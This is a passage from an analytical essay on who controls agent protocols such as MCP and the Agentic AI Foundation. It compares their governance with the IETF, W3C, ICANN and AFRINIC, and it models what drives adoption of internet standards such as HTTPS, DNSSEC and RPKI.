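Several firms acting together could still get a majority. If three employers each supplied 10% of the volunteers, and the limit did not affect anyone else, the three would fill six seats in about 1% of draws. If each supplied 20%, they would do so in about 36%. Duke lists other ways around the limit, such as paying people who work elsewhere or giving a false affiliation. The IETF does not routinely check affiliations. It publishes the list of volunteers and relies on others to notice a false entry or a sudden increase in unfamiliar names.

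Joining the list has also become easier. Qualifying by attendance used to require three trips of about five days each. Since the IETF began to count online attendance, a person can qualify with as few as three log-ins over eight months, and pays no fee if the IETF grants a waiver. Duke warns that one person could now qualify under several names.

This weakness would be worse for an agent protocol, because AI tools can write plausible contributions under any number of invented names. A random draw would need a list that is harder to pad, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project already has one in its list of "members". To become a member, a person needs two to three months of sustained work and support from either one senior maintainer, or two existing members or maintainers from different organisations. The project could draw a nominating committee at random from that list, although its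 leaders would first have to give up some of their power to make appointments.

### Who decides at the AAIF and in MCP

The AAIF's governing board controls the budget and decides on new projects, while MCP's own maintainers approve changes to its specification and code. Large firms could capture either group without capturing the other.

Seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board depend on membership fees, and platinum members hold eight of the nine. They pay $350,000 a year if they already belong to the Linux Foundation, and each gets a seat. Platinum membership is limited to eight, and the same eight have held the places since the launch: Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and together elect one representative. Silver members, who pay between $5,000 and $75,000, and associate members, such as universities,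 have no seat.

Platinum members provide less than half of the money. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members in February. At list prices, they pay a total of $3.6 million a year, compared with $2.8 million from the eight platinum members. Seven more gold members joined in the quarter to October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members in all, more than twice the February total. But the eight platinum places were already full, and the newcomers have not changed the balance of the board.

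The board protects fairly well against capture by a single firm. No company has more than one of the nine seats by right, whereas one employer can hold two of the ten on the IETF's committee. If the board decides by simple majority, as similar funds normally do, five companies could control it. Three could control the IETF's committee, but only by chance, while the five would keep their seats from year to year. If the eight companies with seats by right agree on something that suits them all and harms smaller firms or users, the other 297 members can't outvote them.

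Some of the eight can also block changes on their own. Bucknall and colleagues found that, for a three-year startup period, the charter lets any platinum member that has donated a project veto amendments, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the number of platinum places. They name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the members with this veto. None of the three stopped Google's Agent2Agent from joining in August 2026, which is some evidence that they haven't used the veto to keep out competitors.

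The AAIF also has a technical committee, made up of one appointee from each platinum member, which reviews new project proposals. Nalley (2026), who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon's cloud division, defends the arrangement as open and community-driven in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and members at every level can join working groups on subjects such as identity and security. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that members can lead working groups and propose new ones. Members can therefore make suggestions, but the board and the technical committee can reject them.

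MCP has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who hold the role for life. Six core maintainers serve under them and meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Either lead, acting alone, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that only these two people can decide to make MCP's leadership more accountable.

Under the Model Context Protocol project's published rules, only the leads can propose a change to the governance structure. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote, and a Linux Foundation company must also agree. The core maintainers are a weak check because the leads can dismiss them. The Linux Foundation is a better one, but its only power is to reject changes that the leads propose.

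Bucknall and colleagues also found no way for the community to remove a lead. The contributor rules have a general clause that allows someone to be removed from a role for misconduct or long inactivity, after "appropriate review". It doesn't specify who would review a lead, and it doesn't cover bad decisions.

Like the IETF, MCP assigns roles to individuals and reserves no seats for companies. Yet all the current leads and core maintainers, including Soria Parra and Paul Carleton of Anthropic and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, work for the eight platinum companies. The project's one safeguard against divided loyalties is that a core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group can't share an employer with either side. A cap on the number of core maintainers from one employer would extend this principle to decisions about the protocol itself.

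### How similar foundations share out their seats

The AAIF is one of many funds that the Linux Foundation runs for groups of companies, and the funds' charters differ. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees software for running programs across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a toolkit for building AI models. The CNCF and the PyTorch Foundation both give seats to silver members and to people from the technical side.

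The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports cloud software, divides its board equally among platinum appointees, elected gold members and representatives elected by individual contributors. It limits each company to three people on the board unless the board approves more. FINOS, which covers software for finance, lets gold members elect up to five representatives and silver members elect one (*The Fintech Open Source Foundation Charter*, 2024).

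The table applies each fund's rules to a foundation with 8 platinum members, 25 gold members and at least 30 silver members. The 25 gold members are the 18 that the AAIF announced in February plus the 7 it announced in October. The true number is probably a little higher, because the AAIF had some gold members before February.

| Rules of | Platinum seats | Gold seats | Silver seats | Other seats | Platinum share |
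|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 89% |
| FINOS | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| CNCF | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 44% |
| PyTorch Foundation | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 38% |
| OpenInfra Foundation | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 33% |

The eight companies would lose their majority under any of the other four sets of rules. They would have exactly half the seats under FINOS's rules and less than half under the other three.

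Both the AAIF and FINOS limit the number of platinum members, although Bucknall and colleagues regard the limit as peculiar to the AAIF. FINOS allows 15 at first and 20 at most, which leaves room on its fixed-size board for everyone else. The AAIF's limit keeps the top tier small but reserves no more than one board seat for others.

Most of the additional seats in the table would go to other companies, many of them large. The AAIF's gold members include JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Lenovo. Such companies would sometimes oppose the platinum members, but they wouldn't necessarily represent the office manager in the travel example. The CNCF comes closer to doing so, because it has a separate advisory board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it, and that board's chair sits on the governing board. The consulting firm that paid for the 40 tickets would be eligible for such a board,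 but company A, which sells an assistant built on MCP, would not. At the AAIF, the consulting firm could buy a silver membership but would get no vote.

### Influence under open rules

Open rules don't lead to equal influence. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of IETF drafts from 2010 to 2019. Volunteers with other jobs can't keep up with the email as well as companies' full-time standards staff. Critics also say that a confrontational style puts off people from nonprofit groups.

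The authorship figures on their own are weak evidence of capture. In most volunteer projects a few people do much of the work, and a draft still has to withstand other people's objections. Nor do the figures point to any decision that wrongly favoured a firm. They do show that a company can get many of its ideas onto the agenda by paying people to work on drafts, and the lottery for the nominating committee does not prevent this.

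A more serious case at W3C began in 2012, when Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for web pages to play copy-protected video. The page has the browser pass the encrypted video to a decryption module, a program that unlocks and plays it without letting the viewer save a copy. The standard covers the messages between the page and the module, but the module's inner workings remain secret.

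The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and a W3C member at the time, objected. In the United States and many other countries, it can be illegal to get around copy protection even for a lawful purpose. A researcher who looked for security flaws in a decryption module might be sued, and so might a developer who altered the video to help colour-blind viewers. As a compromise, EFF proposed that W3C adopt the standard if its members promised not to use those laws against such people, but the members did not agree on such a promise.

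Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017 without it. EFF appealed, and W3C's member organisations voted on the appeal. Of the 185 that took part, 108 supported the standard, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

W3C had a reasonable defence for publishing EME. Film companies already protected their videos with plug-ins, which had wide access to a viewer's computer. If the web had stopped showing protected films, the companies would have moved them to separate apps. With a common standard, a browser could confine the decryption module and limit what it learned about the viewer. W3C had no power to change copyright law, and refusing to publish EME would not have stopped it, because the major browsers already supported it.

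This is a good defence of the standard but a weaker one of leaving out the promise, because including it would not have required any change to the technology. W3C could reply that film companies and browser makers would have taken their work elsewhere rather than sign. That may be true, but it would mean that the large companies' ability to leave decided the matter. EME passes two parts of the test for success, since W3C reached a decision and browsers adopted it. People still dispute whether it served W3C's purpose of a web open to all. Leaving out the promise is the strongest evidence of capture here, because it left the companies free to sue and gave ordinary users nothing in return.

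The procedure was open and was not rigged. W3C allowed an appeal, held a vote and announced the result. But only paying member organisations could vote, and the companies behind the proposal controlled the browsers that people used.

A handful of AI companies have similar control over the applications that connect agents to tools. Nalley describes how OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and two other products soon supported it. Nalley presents this as a success for neutral governance, which is fair, since two competitors agreed on one format and also drew on a community project. But if they agreed on something users disliked, a refusal by MCP's maintainers would probably have as little effect as a W3C refusal would have had on EME.

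### Participation, process and results

Political scientists distinguish three grounds on which people might accept a body's authority, and Bucknall and colleagues apply them to MCP. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say. Throughput legitimacy depends on how decisions are made, such as whether the process is transparent and whether anyone can hold the deciders to account. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve the people affected. Fritz Scharpf wrote about input and output legitimacy in the context of the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput.

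EME did fairly well on throughput because its process was published and allowed an appeal, but badly on input because most viewers had no representative. The IETF's draw and recall rules improve its throughput, but its input is narrower than "open to anyone" suggests, since a few thousand engineers write rules for billions of people.

MCP has a mixed record. Anyone can contribute, which helps with input, but the AAIF's distribution of seats weakens it. On throughput, the maintainers must publicly record their decisions and the supporting discussion. Outsiders can therefore learn why the leads rejected a proposal, but they can't replace the leads. Bucknall and colleagues don't judge output or accuse anyone of abusing power. By the test used for the internet bodies, MCP is exposed to capture, though nobody has shown that capture has occurred.

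Many developers will reasonably care more about whether MCP works than about who sits on a board. Who decides matters more when results turn bad or people disagree about what a good result is. In the travel example, a rule requiring every server to ask for confirmation before a purchase would suit the consulting firm but annoy sellers who want quick sales. Someone has to choose between them, and the losing side is more likely to accept the choice if it was heard and can hope to replace the people who decide.

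### Faster decisions and the freedom to leave

Defenders of concentrated control argue that it is faster, especially in an emergency. If thousands of servers share a dangerous flaw, two people with the authority to approve a repair can do so today, without waiting for a committee to meet next month. The Model Context Protocol project also limits the number of core maintainers to keep its technical vision coherent as it grows. Bucknall and colleagues accept that central control might help security, since leaders could insist on protections that individual companies would rather put off.

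MCP's leaders have at times acted quickly. They introduced one method for registering agents with servers in March 2025 and had chosen a replacement by November. But they can also refuse a fix quickly, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it rejected a security firm's proposed change, saying the problem lay outside the protocol. Nobody outside the project's leadership could force a review of that decision, whether or not it was right.

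Fast decisions also help less than they seem to, because people still have to install the result. Four months after MCP's July 2026 revision, most of the servers that Wang and colleagues could check still supported only the old version. A few extra weeks of consultation would have added little to that delay. Central authority helps most with urgent repairs to the software kits, because developers can install those without waiting for everyone else.

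The authority to act quickly doesn't require a post for life. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Contributors to Kubernetes, the CNCF's best-known project, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project names the programming language Python as one of the models for its hierarchy. Python's founder held a lifetime post until he stepped down in 2018, and its core developers now elect a council of five instead. MCP could let its leads order an emergency repair on their own and have someone else review the decision afterwards.

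MCP's leaders may loosen their control once the protocol is stable. The project has said that it started from the way people already made decisions and would develop its governance from there, and the IETF also began with appointed leaders. But the IETF changed because its engineers revolted, not because its board planned to hand over power. Bucknall and colleagues found no time limit on any of the arrangements apart from the AAIF's three-year startup period.

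The other common defence is that dissatisfied developers can leave. MCP's licence allows anyone to copy the specification and code, change them and start a rival version, called a fork. Developers could do this if the leads favoured their own employers too openly. This threat has restrained the leaders of many open-source projects, even when no one carried it out.

Network effects weaken the threat of forking a protocol. A forked text editor still works, but no agent yet supports a new fork of MCP. Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition is probably infeasible at MCP's present size, partly because the companies best able to back a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. They add that people who never contributed to MCP may also have an interest in how it is run, and the right to copy its code doesn't help them.

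The power to leave is therefore distributed much like the board seats. If OpenAI or Google switched to another version, many tool publishers would have to follow, so the leads have good reason to listen to those two companies. The small developer in the travel example has the same legal right to fork MCP, but company A's assistant would keep using the original and could no longer call the developer's server.

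## Holding the governing body to account

A small developer who can't realistically leave MCP depends on someone else being able to overrule MCP's leaders. When a private body runs something essential, a government, a court or the body's own members could play that role. ICANN has faced all three. AFRINIC, the regional internet registry for Africa, has been in court since 2021 with a company whose addresses it tried to take back, and was left without a working board during the dispute.

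### What replaced the US government

Until 2016, ICANN maintained the central records of the domain name system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department could give the contract to someone else when it expired. In March 2012 the department cancelled its call for bids because no proposal met its requirements, and extended ICANN's contract by six months while it tried again. ICANN won the second round that July.

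Other governments disliked one country having this power, even if that country rarely used it. In 2014 the United States offered to give the power up, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. The contract expired on 30 September 2016, and new ICANN bylaws took effect the next day.

Those bylaws created the Empowered Community, an association under California law that can take ICANN to court. Its members are five groups that already existed within ICANN and represent the regional address registries, the managers of country domains such as .fr, the businesses and others concerned with general domains such as .com, governments, and individual internet users.

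ICANN's *Empowered Community* lists the association's nine powers. The association can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, and ICANN's board needs its approval to change the "fundamental" bylaws. The association can also remove single directors or the whole board, inspect certain records, and start a formal review of a decision. To act, it needs the support of at least three of the five groups and no more than one objection, so a vote of three to two fails. Recalling the whole board requires the support of four groups. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* explains that these thresholds require broad agreement but stop any one group from blocking the rest.

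The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual users, has twice tried to use these powers and failed. ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its accountability and security, but ICANN had been postponing them. In May 2026 its board approved a bylaw change to pause them formally while people work out a new system. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC objected that the last accountability review reported in May 2020 and that the next might not report until September 2029. It also accused ICANN of putting revenue from new domain endings first. ALAC is a party to this argument, and its 2029 date assumes the longest delay the change allows.

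The petition reached the Empowered Community on 1 June. Eight days later, *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (Valdez, Zuck and colleagues, 2026) certified that the petition had ended because none of the other four groups supported it. ALAC's 2025 petition to restart the accountability review had failed for the same reason (Empowered Community Administration, 2025).

The other groups may have thought a pause was sensible. They are active, since the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified their approval of two changes to fundamental bylaws in July. But a petition with only one backer ends before the whole community discusses it in public, so the group that speaks for ordinary users needs another group's support to reach that discussion.

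### Independent Review and the .web auction

Someone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask the board to reconsider, but according to Domain Incite this very rarely changes anything. An Independent Review is a better option for anyone who believes ICANN broke its own bylaws. Three outside panellists hear the case, and ICANN loses fairly regularly. ICANN used to treat the panels' findings as advice, but the 2016 bylaws made them binding.

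The dispute over .web tested the newer rules. In July 2016 the company Nu Dotco won the right to run .web with an auction bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, had confidentially agreed to supply the money in return for later control of .web. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that this broke the application rules and began an Independent Review in November 2018.

The panel ruled in May 2021 that ICANN had violated its bylaws, because its staff had moved towards a contract with Nu Dotco without deciding whether Afilias's complaint was valid, and its board had put off the question. But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or award .web to Afilias, and told the board to decide. The board found in Nu Dotco's favour in April 2023, and the company that had taken over Afilias's claim began a second review that year.

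Afilias had won its case without getting .web. The review forced ICANN to make a decision it had avoided, and there is good reason for a panel to stop there, because one that chose who got a domain would be running the domain name system itself. The delay of nearly seven years between the auction and the board's ruling is harder to defend, though at least nobody was using a .web address yet.

### The attempted sale of .org

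The sale of the .org registry would have affected people immediately. Over 10 million domain names end in .org, and many belong to charities and other nonprofits. The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit that the Internet Society created, maintains the list of those names and charges for each one. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm founded that year, for $1.135 billion.

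The Internet Society wanted an endowment so that it would no longer depend on income from domain names. Opponents pointed out that ICANN had lifted the limit on .org prices only months earlier, and that a charity can't easily give up a web address its donors know. Ethos promised to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still let prices more than double (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The plan also involved $360 million of debt, which PIR would have to repay from fees. Some nonprofits feared that a commercial owner would be quicker to take down websites when a government complained.

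PIR needed ICANN's consent for the sale under its contract. Digital Watch's *PIR asks ICANN to review .org sale until end of February* reports PIR's position that ICANN could consider only whether .org would remain secure, reliable and stable. On that view, ICANN could not consider PIR's change from a nonprofit to a business. The argument had some force because ICANN's remit was narrow.

On 31 December 2019 the address registries' group in the Empowered Community asked to inspect ICANN's records about the sale. Nobody had publicly used this inspection power before. ICANN's general counsel refused, saying that the power covered only financial accounts and board minutes, and that neither contained anything about the sale. Domain Incite noted that in many ways the power was weaker than ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy, which anyone can use. The Empowered Community could not veto the sale.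 It could have threatened to recall the board or begun an Independent Review, but did neither.

California had more leverage because ICANN is a Californian charity, which the state's attorney general supervises and can take to court. His office asked ICANN for documents in January 2020, although Domain Name Wire found that it soon let ICANN hold back some of them. On 15 April, the day before the board was due to consider the sale, Attorney General Xavier Becerra urged ICANN to reject it. He objected to the debt and to the secrecy about who was behind Ethos, and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary. The board postponed its decision and then refused consent on 30 April, so the Internet Society kept PIR. The board cited the debt, the change to a for-profit owner and the lack of a convincing plan to protect .org's users.

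The Empowered Community's formal powers seem to have contributed very little to this. The timing suggests that Becerra's letter mattered a lot, but ICANN had also heard months of protest from nonprofits and members of Congress, and might have refused anyway. Becerra's objections were largely the same as theirs, so the state probably took its arguments from the protesters and made them riskier for ICANN to ignore.

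People outside the United States may not find this very reassuring. The federal government gave up its special role in 2016 so that no single government would oversee ICANN. Less than four years later, an official elected by Californians had influence over .org that no African or Asian government had.

### How AFRINIC lost its board

AFRINIC is a company in Mauritius that has distributed internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean since 2005. Addresses in the older format, IPv4, are scarce, so people who hold large blocks can lease or sell them. Starting in 2013, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company led by Lu Heng. At $20 each, less than buyers were paying in 2021, those addresses would be worth about $126 million.

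AFRINIC tried to take the addresses back in 2021, and Cloud Innovation went to court. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025), a commentary by an academic group, traces the conflict to a disagreement about using addresses outside the region where they were issued. AFRINIC regards addresses as a public resource for networks that need them. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings from 2020 to 2023, and Cloud Innovation started 32 of them. One claim was for $1.8 billion. In July 2021 a court let Cloud Innovation freeze AFRINIC's bank accounts, and the order stood until October.

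By September 2023 the board had shrunk to four directors and couldn't act, because its rules required five for a meeting. AFRINIC had been without a chief executive since November 2022 and had last held an annual members' meeting in June 2022. Cloud Innovation asked the court for a receiver, a person appointed to take charge of a company's affairs. On 12 September 2023 the court appointed one to preserve AFRINIC's assets and complete the election of a new board within six months.

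AFRINIC's lawyers wanted to argue that Cloud Innovation had itself caused the crisis, but the judge excluded them because AFRINIC had no working board to instruct them. One director filed an appeal anyway, although his three-year term had ended ten days earlier and, even with him, the board was too small to authorise an appeal. The Supreme Court of Mauritius gave its judgment 13 months later, in *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024).

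He had argued that a director stays in office until the next annual meeting, and AFRINIC had not held one. The judges replied that directors could then stay in office forever by never holding a meeting. Their reading prevents that abuse, but it left AFRINIC without anyone who could challenge the receivership. The appeal court therefore never considered whether the receivership was justified. The court said a new board was a matter of the "utmost urgency" and gave the receiver two months to complete an election.

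### Two elections and a petition to dissolve the registry

That deadline passed as well. A new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, held a vote in June 2025. A member could carry proxies for at most five others, but one person could represent any number of members with powers of attorney, which are documents authorising someone to act for another. Some members arrived to vote and learned that someone had already presented a document in their name. The organisers suspended voting on 23 June, and Dabee annulled the election after finding a forged power of attorney.

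This account comes mainly from ICANN, which had already taken Dabee to court over the election. In *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election*, ICANN's chief executive, Lindqvist (2025), wrote that the court had ordered Dabee to counter the impression that one member had too much influence. BTW Media's *AFRINIC elections 2025* reports that the court refused ICANN's request to replace the nominating committee and said ICANN had no standing to make it. ICANN's letters link BTW Media to Cloud Innovation's chief executive. The two accounts concern different requests, so both may be accurate.

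In July 2025 Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that only a court-supervised handover would protect the networks that depend on AFRINIC. Lindqvist (2025), in *ICANN's Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology*, replied that the addresses are not AFRINIC's assets and that nobody may use them to benefit a single creditor or member. He also accused Cloud Innovation of seeking control for commercial gain. ISPA, an association of South African internet providers that had objected to the June election, warned in *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) that dissolution could tie up the unassigned addresses in litigation, and that African networks would then have to lease addresses from brokers.

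The government of Mauritius responded on 18 July by making AFRINIC a "declared company", which allows the state to investigate it. Members elected a new board in September 2025, 18 months after the court's original deadline.

The election did not end the receivership. Dabee applied to end it on 8 October 2025, according to a joint statement with AFRINIC's board, but Cloud Innovation objected. AFRINIC says Cloud Innovation also wants the court to invalidate the new directors' appointments. Dabee was still acting as receiver in late October 2026, when he demanded that the government's company register remove Cloud Innovation's name.

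Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register after court*, explains that the dispute matters because registered members may vote and appoint directors under company law. Cloud Innovation relies on an order of 11 June 2025 telling AFRINIC to register it as a member. Nkosi reports the order from Cloud Innovation's own transcription. AFRINIC cites an oral ruling eight days later that described the company as simply a "resource member", meaning a customer that receives addresses.

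The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is still pending. On 14 May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the case, according to AFRINIC (2026). The court also issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation, whose subsidiary had published a claim that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. In November, the consultant Emmanuel Vitus reported in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* that the court had reinstated the petition after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained an earlier absence. Vitus expects the case to return to court in February 2027, but the date comes from an unnamed judge, and he found no published order that sets it.

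Networks in Africa kept their addresses throughout, because they don't need AFRINIC's permission each time they send data. The receiver also kept approving new allocations despite Cloud Innovation's objections. Technical operations were therefore disrupted much less than a reader of the court record would expect. But AFRINIC's governance stalled, and AFRINIC says the litigation has cost it millions of dollars.

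ICANN may be right to fear capture, but suspecting a motive doesn't prove it. Cloud Innovation has won court orders, including one from 2021 that it says stopped AFRINIC from ending its membership and reclaiming the addresses. A registry that can cut off a customer's business should expect the customer to sue. AFRINIC was vulnerable because it couldn't replace its directors while it was being sued.

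### Rules for replacing a regional registry

ICANN recognises the regional registries under a 2001 policy called ICP-2. The policy lists requirements for a new registry, such as support from networks in its region, neutrality and proper record-keeping, but gives no procedure for withdrawing recognition. In December 2024, ICANN adopted procedures for checking whether existing registries still comply. Lindqvist threatened to use them several times in mid-2025, but could not say what would happen if AFRINIC failed the check.

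The address registries' policy council published drafts of a replacement in 2025. The drafts would turn the entry requirements into permanent obligations, provide for audits, and set out how a registry could lose its recognition. A registry that lost recognition would have to help transfer its services to another operator.

ICANN and the other registries could use this power to punish a registry for unpopular policies. Splitting the decision between ICANN and the registries reduces that risk but makes a quick rescue less likely. ICANN's decisions also don't bind a court in Mauritius. If the court ordered a receiver to keep AFRINIC's records where they were, a replacement might have the right to run the registry without the data it needs to do so.

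Escrow would help with this. The registry would regularly deposit a copy of its data with an independent company, which would release it if the registry failed. ICANN already requires this of the companies that sell domain names, and in July 2025 Lindqvist proposed it for all five regional registries. He had asked AFRINIC about its backups on 25 June and still had no answer three weeks later.

### A checklist for agent registries and protocols

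The cases above suggest six conditions for anyone who runs an agent registry or maintains a protocol. An outsider could check most of them from published documents.

1. People outside the leadership can remove the leaders, and a caretaker with a fixed time limit takes over if too few remain.
2. A publisher who loses a listing can appeal to reviewers whom the operator did not choose, and they must answer within days.
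3. The rules name a court or arbitrator that can order the operator to act.
4. An independent party holds a recent copy of the data and has tested it.
5. A named successor has agreed to take over, and has the right to use the registry's name and web address.
6. No member can halt operations by withholding money or staff, and the operator has reserves that a dispute with one member would not exhaust.

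A leaderless agent registry would cause trouble sooner than AFRINIC did, because a tool server can change overnight, while an address record remains useful for years if nobody touches it. If company C lost its board the week before a listed email server began copying users' messages, A's assistant would keep calling that server, and C might have nobody with authority to delist it. The caretaker therefore needs the power to remove dangerous entries as well as preserve C's assets.

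The official MCP registry needs escrow because its listings, which anyone can download, don't include the private account records that show who may change each listing. Without those records, a successor would have to ask tens of thousands of publishers to prove their identity again, and impostors would surely pose as publishers. The successor would also need control of the registry's web address, since software already looks for listings there.

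MCP fails the first condition because outsiders have no way to remove its leads. Whether it meets the third is less clear. The AAIF belongs to the Linux Foundation, which is a trade association under US tax law, and state attorneys general generally supervise trade associations less closely than charities. A state official therefore might not step in as Becerra did for .org. Developers would be safer if the rules included a right of appeal and a time limit much shorter than the two and a half years that Afilias waited for its panel.

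Money is less of a worry, because at list prices one platinum member pays less than 5% of what the AAIF's eight platinum and 25 gold members pay together. Staff could be a bigger problem, because the companies on the AAIF's board employ all of MCP's lead and core maintainers. If one company reassigned its engineers after a dispute, the foundation would still have its budget but might struggle to find anyone else who knew the protocol well enough to repair it.

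## Getting standards adopted when nobody can require them

A protocol's maintainers could meet every condition on that checklist and still publish standards that nobody uses. Neither the IETF nor the AAIF can make a company adopt a standard. A company that adopts a new one pays for the work immediately but may benefit little until enough others adopt it too.

### A model of adoption

Suppose a standard costs each company 30 units to adopt and maintain, and brings it 1 unit of benefit for each 1% of the other companies that have adopted it. A company that adopts the standard has a net loss of 20 units if 10% of the others have adopted it, a net gain of 20 if 50% have, and a net gain of 70 if all have. But the first company to adopt loses 30, so a standard that would benefit everyone can go unused.

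Adopting a standard is worthwhile when *bx* > *c*, where *x* is the percentage of others who have adopted it, *b* is the benefit per percentage point and *c* is the cost. The threshold is therefore *c*/*b*, which is 30% if the benefit is 1 unit per percentage point and the cost is 30 units. Adopters have a reason to give up below the threshold, while above it others have a reason to join and adoption sustains itself. Cutting the cost to 5 units lowers the threshold to 5%.

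Some standards also bring adopters a benefit *s* even if no one else adopts them, and holdouts sometimes face a penalty *p*. The threshold then becomes (*c* − *s* − *p*)/*b*. For example, if the cost *c* is 30, *s* is 10, *p* is 15 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 5%.

Costs also differ between companies, which can leave adoption stuck halfway. If half the companies face a cost of 20 and the other half a cost of 120, adoption that gets past 20% will climb to 50% and stop. The higher-cost half would lose money even if everyone joined, because the benefit can't exceed 100.

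A safer standard is also harder to get adopted if it arrives late. Bucknall and colleagues cite research on how people anchor on the price of what they already have. Someone used to an insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even though they would have paid that price if the insecure product had never existed.

### The record of four internet standards

Most of the adoption figures below come from Bucknall and colleagues, who checked the IPv6 and DNSSEC measurements in October 2026.

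| Standard | What it does | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Supplies far more numerical addresses than the older IPv4 | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites by default in 2017 |
| DNSSEC | Signs domain name records so that others can detect forgeries | 2005 | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Lets an address holder state which network may announce its addresses | 2012 | Recently reached 50% |

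DNSSEC fits the model best. Domain owners add the signatures, and the servers that look up names for users check them. Neither step is worth much until the other is common. A mistake also makes a domain unreachable for users whose servers check signatures. The messaging company Slack cut off some of its users for up to a day in 2021 while trying to turn DNSSEC on. Financial incentives can offset these drawbacks. The Dutch registry gave a discount to companies that sold signed .nl names, and most .nl names are now signed.

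IPv6 fits the simple model less well. A device with only an IPv6 address can't talk directly to a website with only an IPv4 address, so a network that adopts IPv6 has to run both until nearly everyone has moved. The model predicts that adoption will either collapse or run to completion, but after 28 years IPv6 is at about half, probably because the costs and benefits differ between networks. A mobile operator that needed millions of new addresses benefited immediately, while a company with plenty of IPv4 addresses, or equipment that lets many customers share one, still has little reason to hurry.

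The adoption of RPKI, a security standard for internet routing, shows that who adopts a standard matters as well as how many do. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and by default they accept these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, a Pakistani operator trying to block YouTube domestically diverted much of the site's worldwide traffic to its own network by mistake. With RPKI, an address holder publishes a record of which network may announce its addresses, usually through a form on its regional registry's website. The record protects the holder only if other networks reject announcements that contradict it. A few large carriers handle most long-distance traffic, and when several of them began rejecting such announcements around 2020, publishing a record became worthwhile for everyone else.

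### What moved web encryption

Before about 2015, HTTPS was common mainly on sites that handled payments, because the payment card industry required it. Other sites had to buy and install a certificate, a process described as "notoriously difficult" in a source quoted by Bucknall and colleagues. Even in 2017, most smaller sites did not support HTTPS.

The obstacle was that eavesdropping mostly harmed a website's visitors and did little harm to the website itself. Browsers had supported HTTPS for years, so a site could use it whether or not any other site did. In the model's terms, *c* was larger than *s* and *b* was close to zero, so waiting for other sites to adopt HTTPS would never have helped.

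Three changes altered the calculation:

- Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free certificates to the public in December 2015, with software that installs and renews them automatically. This cut *c*.
- Browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, which created a penalty *p*. Google's Chrome put "Not secure" on pages that collected passwords or card numbers in January 2017, and on every unencrypted page in July 2018.
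- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, which raised *x* directly.

According to Google's Chrome data, HTTPS accounted for 30% to 45% of page visits in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020. Because these figures count visits, popular sites weigh more than they would in a count of websites. The three changes came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed. The federal requirement probably contributed the least on its own, because federal sites are a tiny part of the web. Its main value may have been to show that large, old organisations could switch to HTTPS.

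The share of sites using encryption mattered indirectly. If Chrome had put a warning on every unencrypted page in 2015, most pages would have carried one and people would have learned to ignore the warnings. The warnings became useful once free certificates had made encryption normal.

### The login problem in MCP

MCP has already had to replace part of its security. Many tool servers act on a user's account with another service. Users usually grant this access through a standard called OAuth, so that they don't have to hand over a password. Suppose company D let the consulting firm's assistant use the firm's travel account. The office manager would sign in on a web page and approve the request. The page would send a one-time code to a return address belonging to the assistant, and the assistant would exchange the code for an access token that lets it use the account.

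The server has to know which return addresses belong to the assistant. On the ordinary web, developers register their applications manually in advance. That is impractical when many applications may each connect to thousands of servers, so in March 2025 the MCP specification recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which an application registers itself and its return address the first time it connects.

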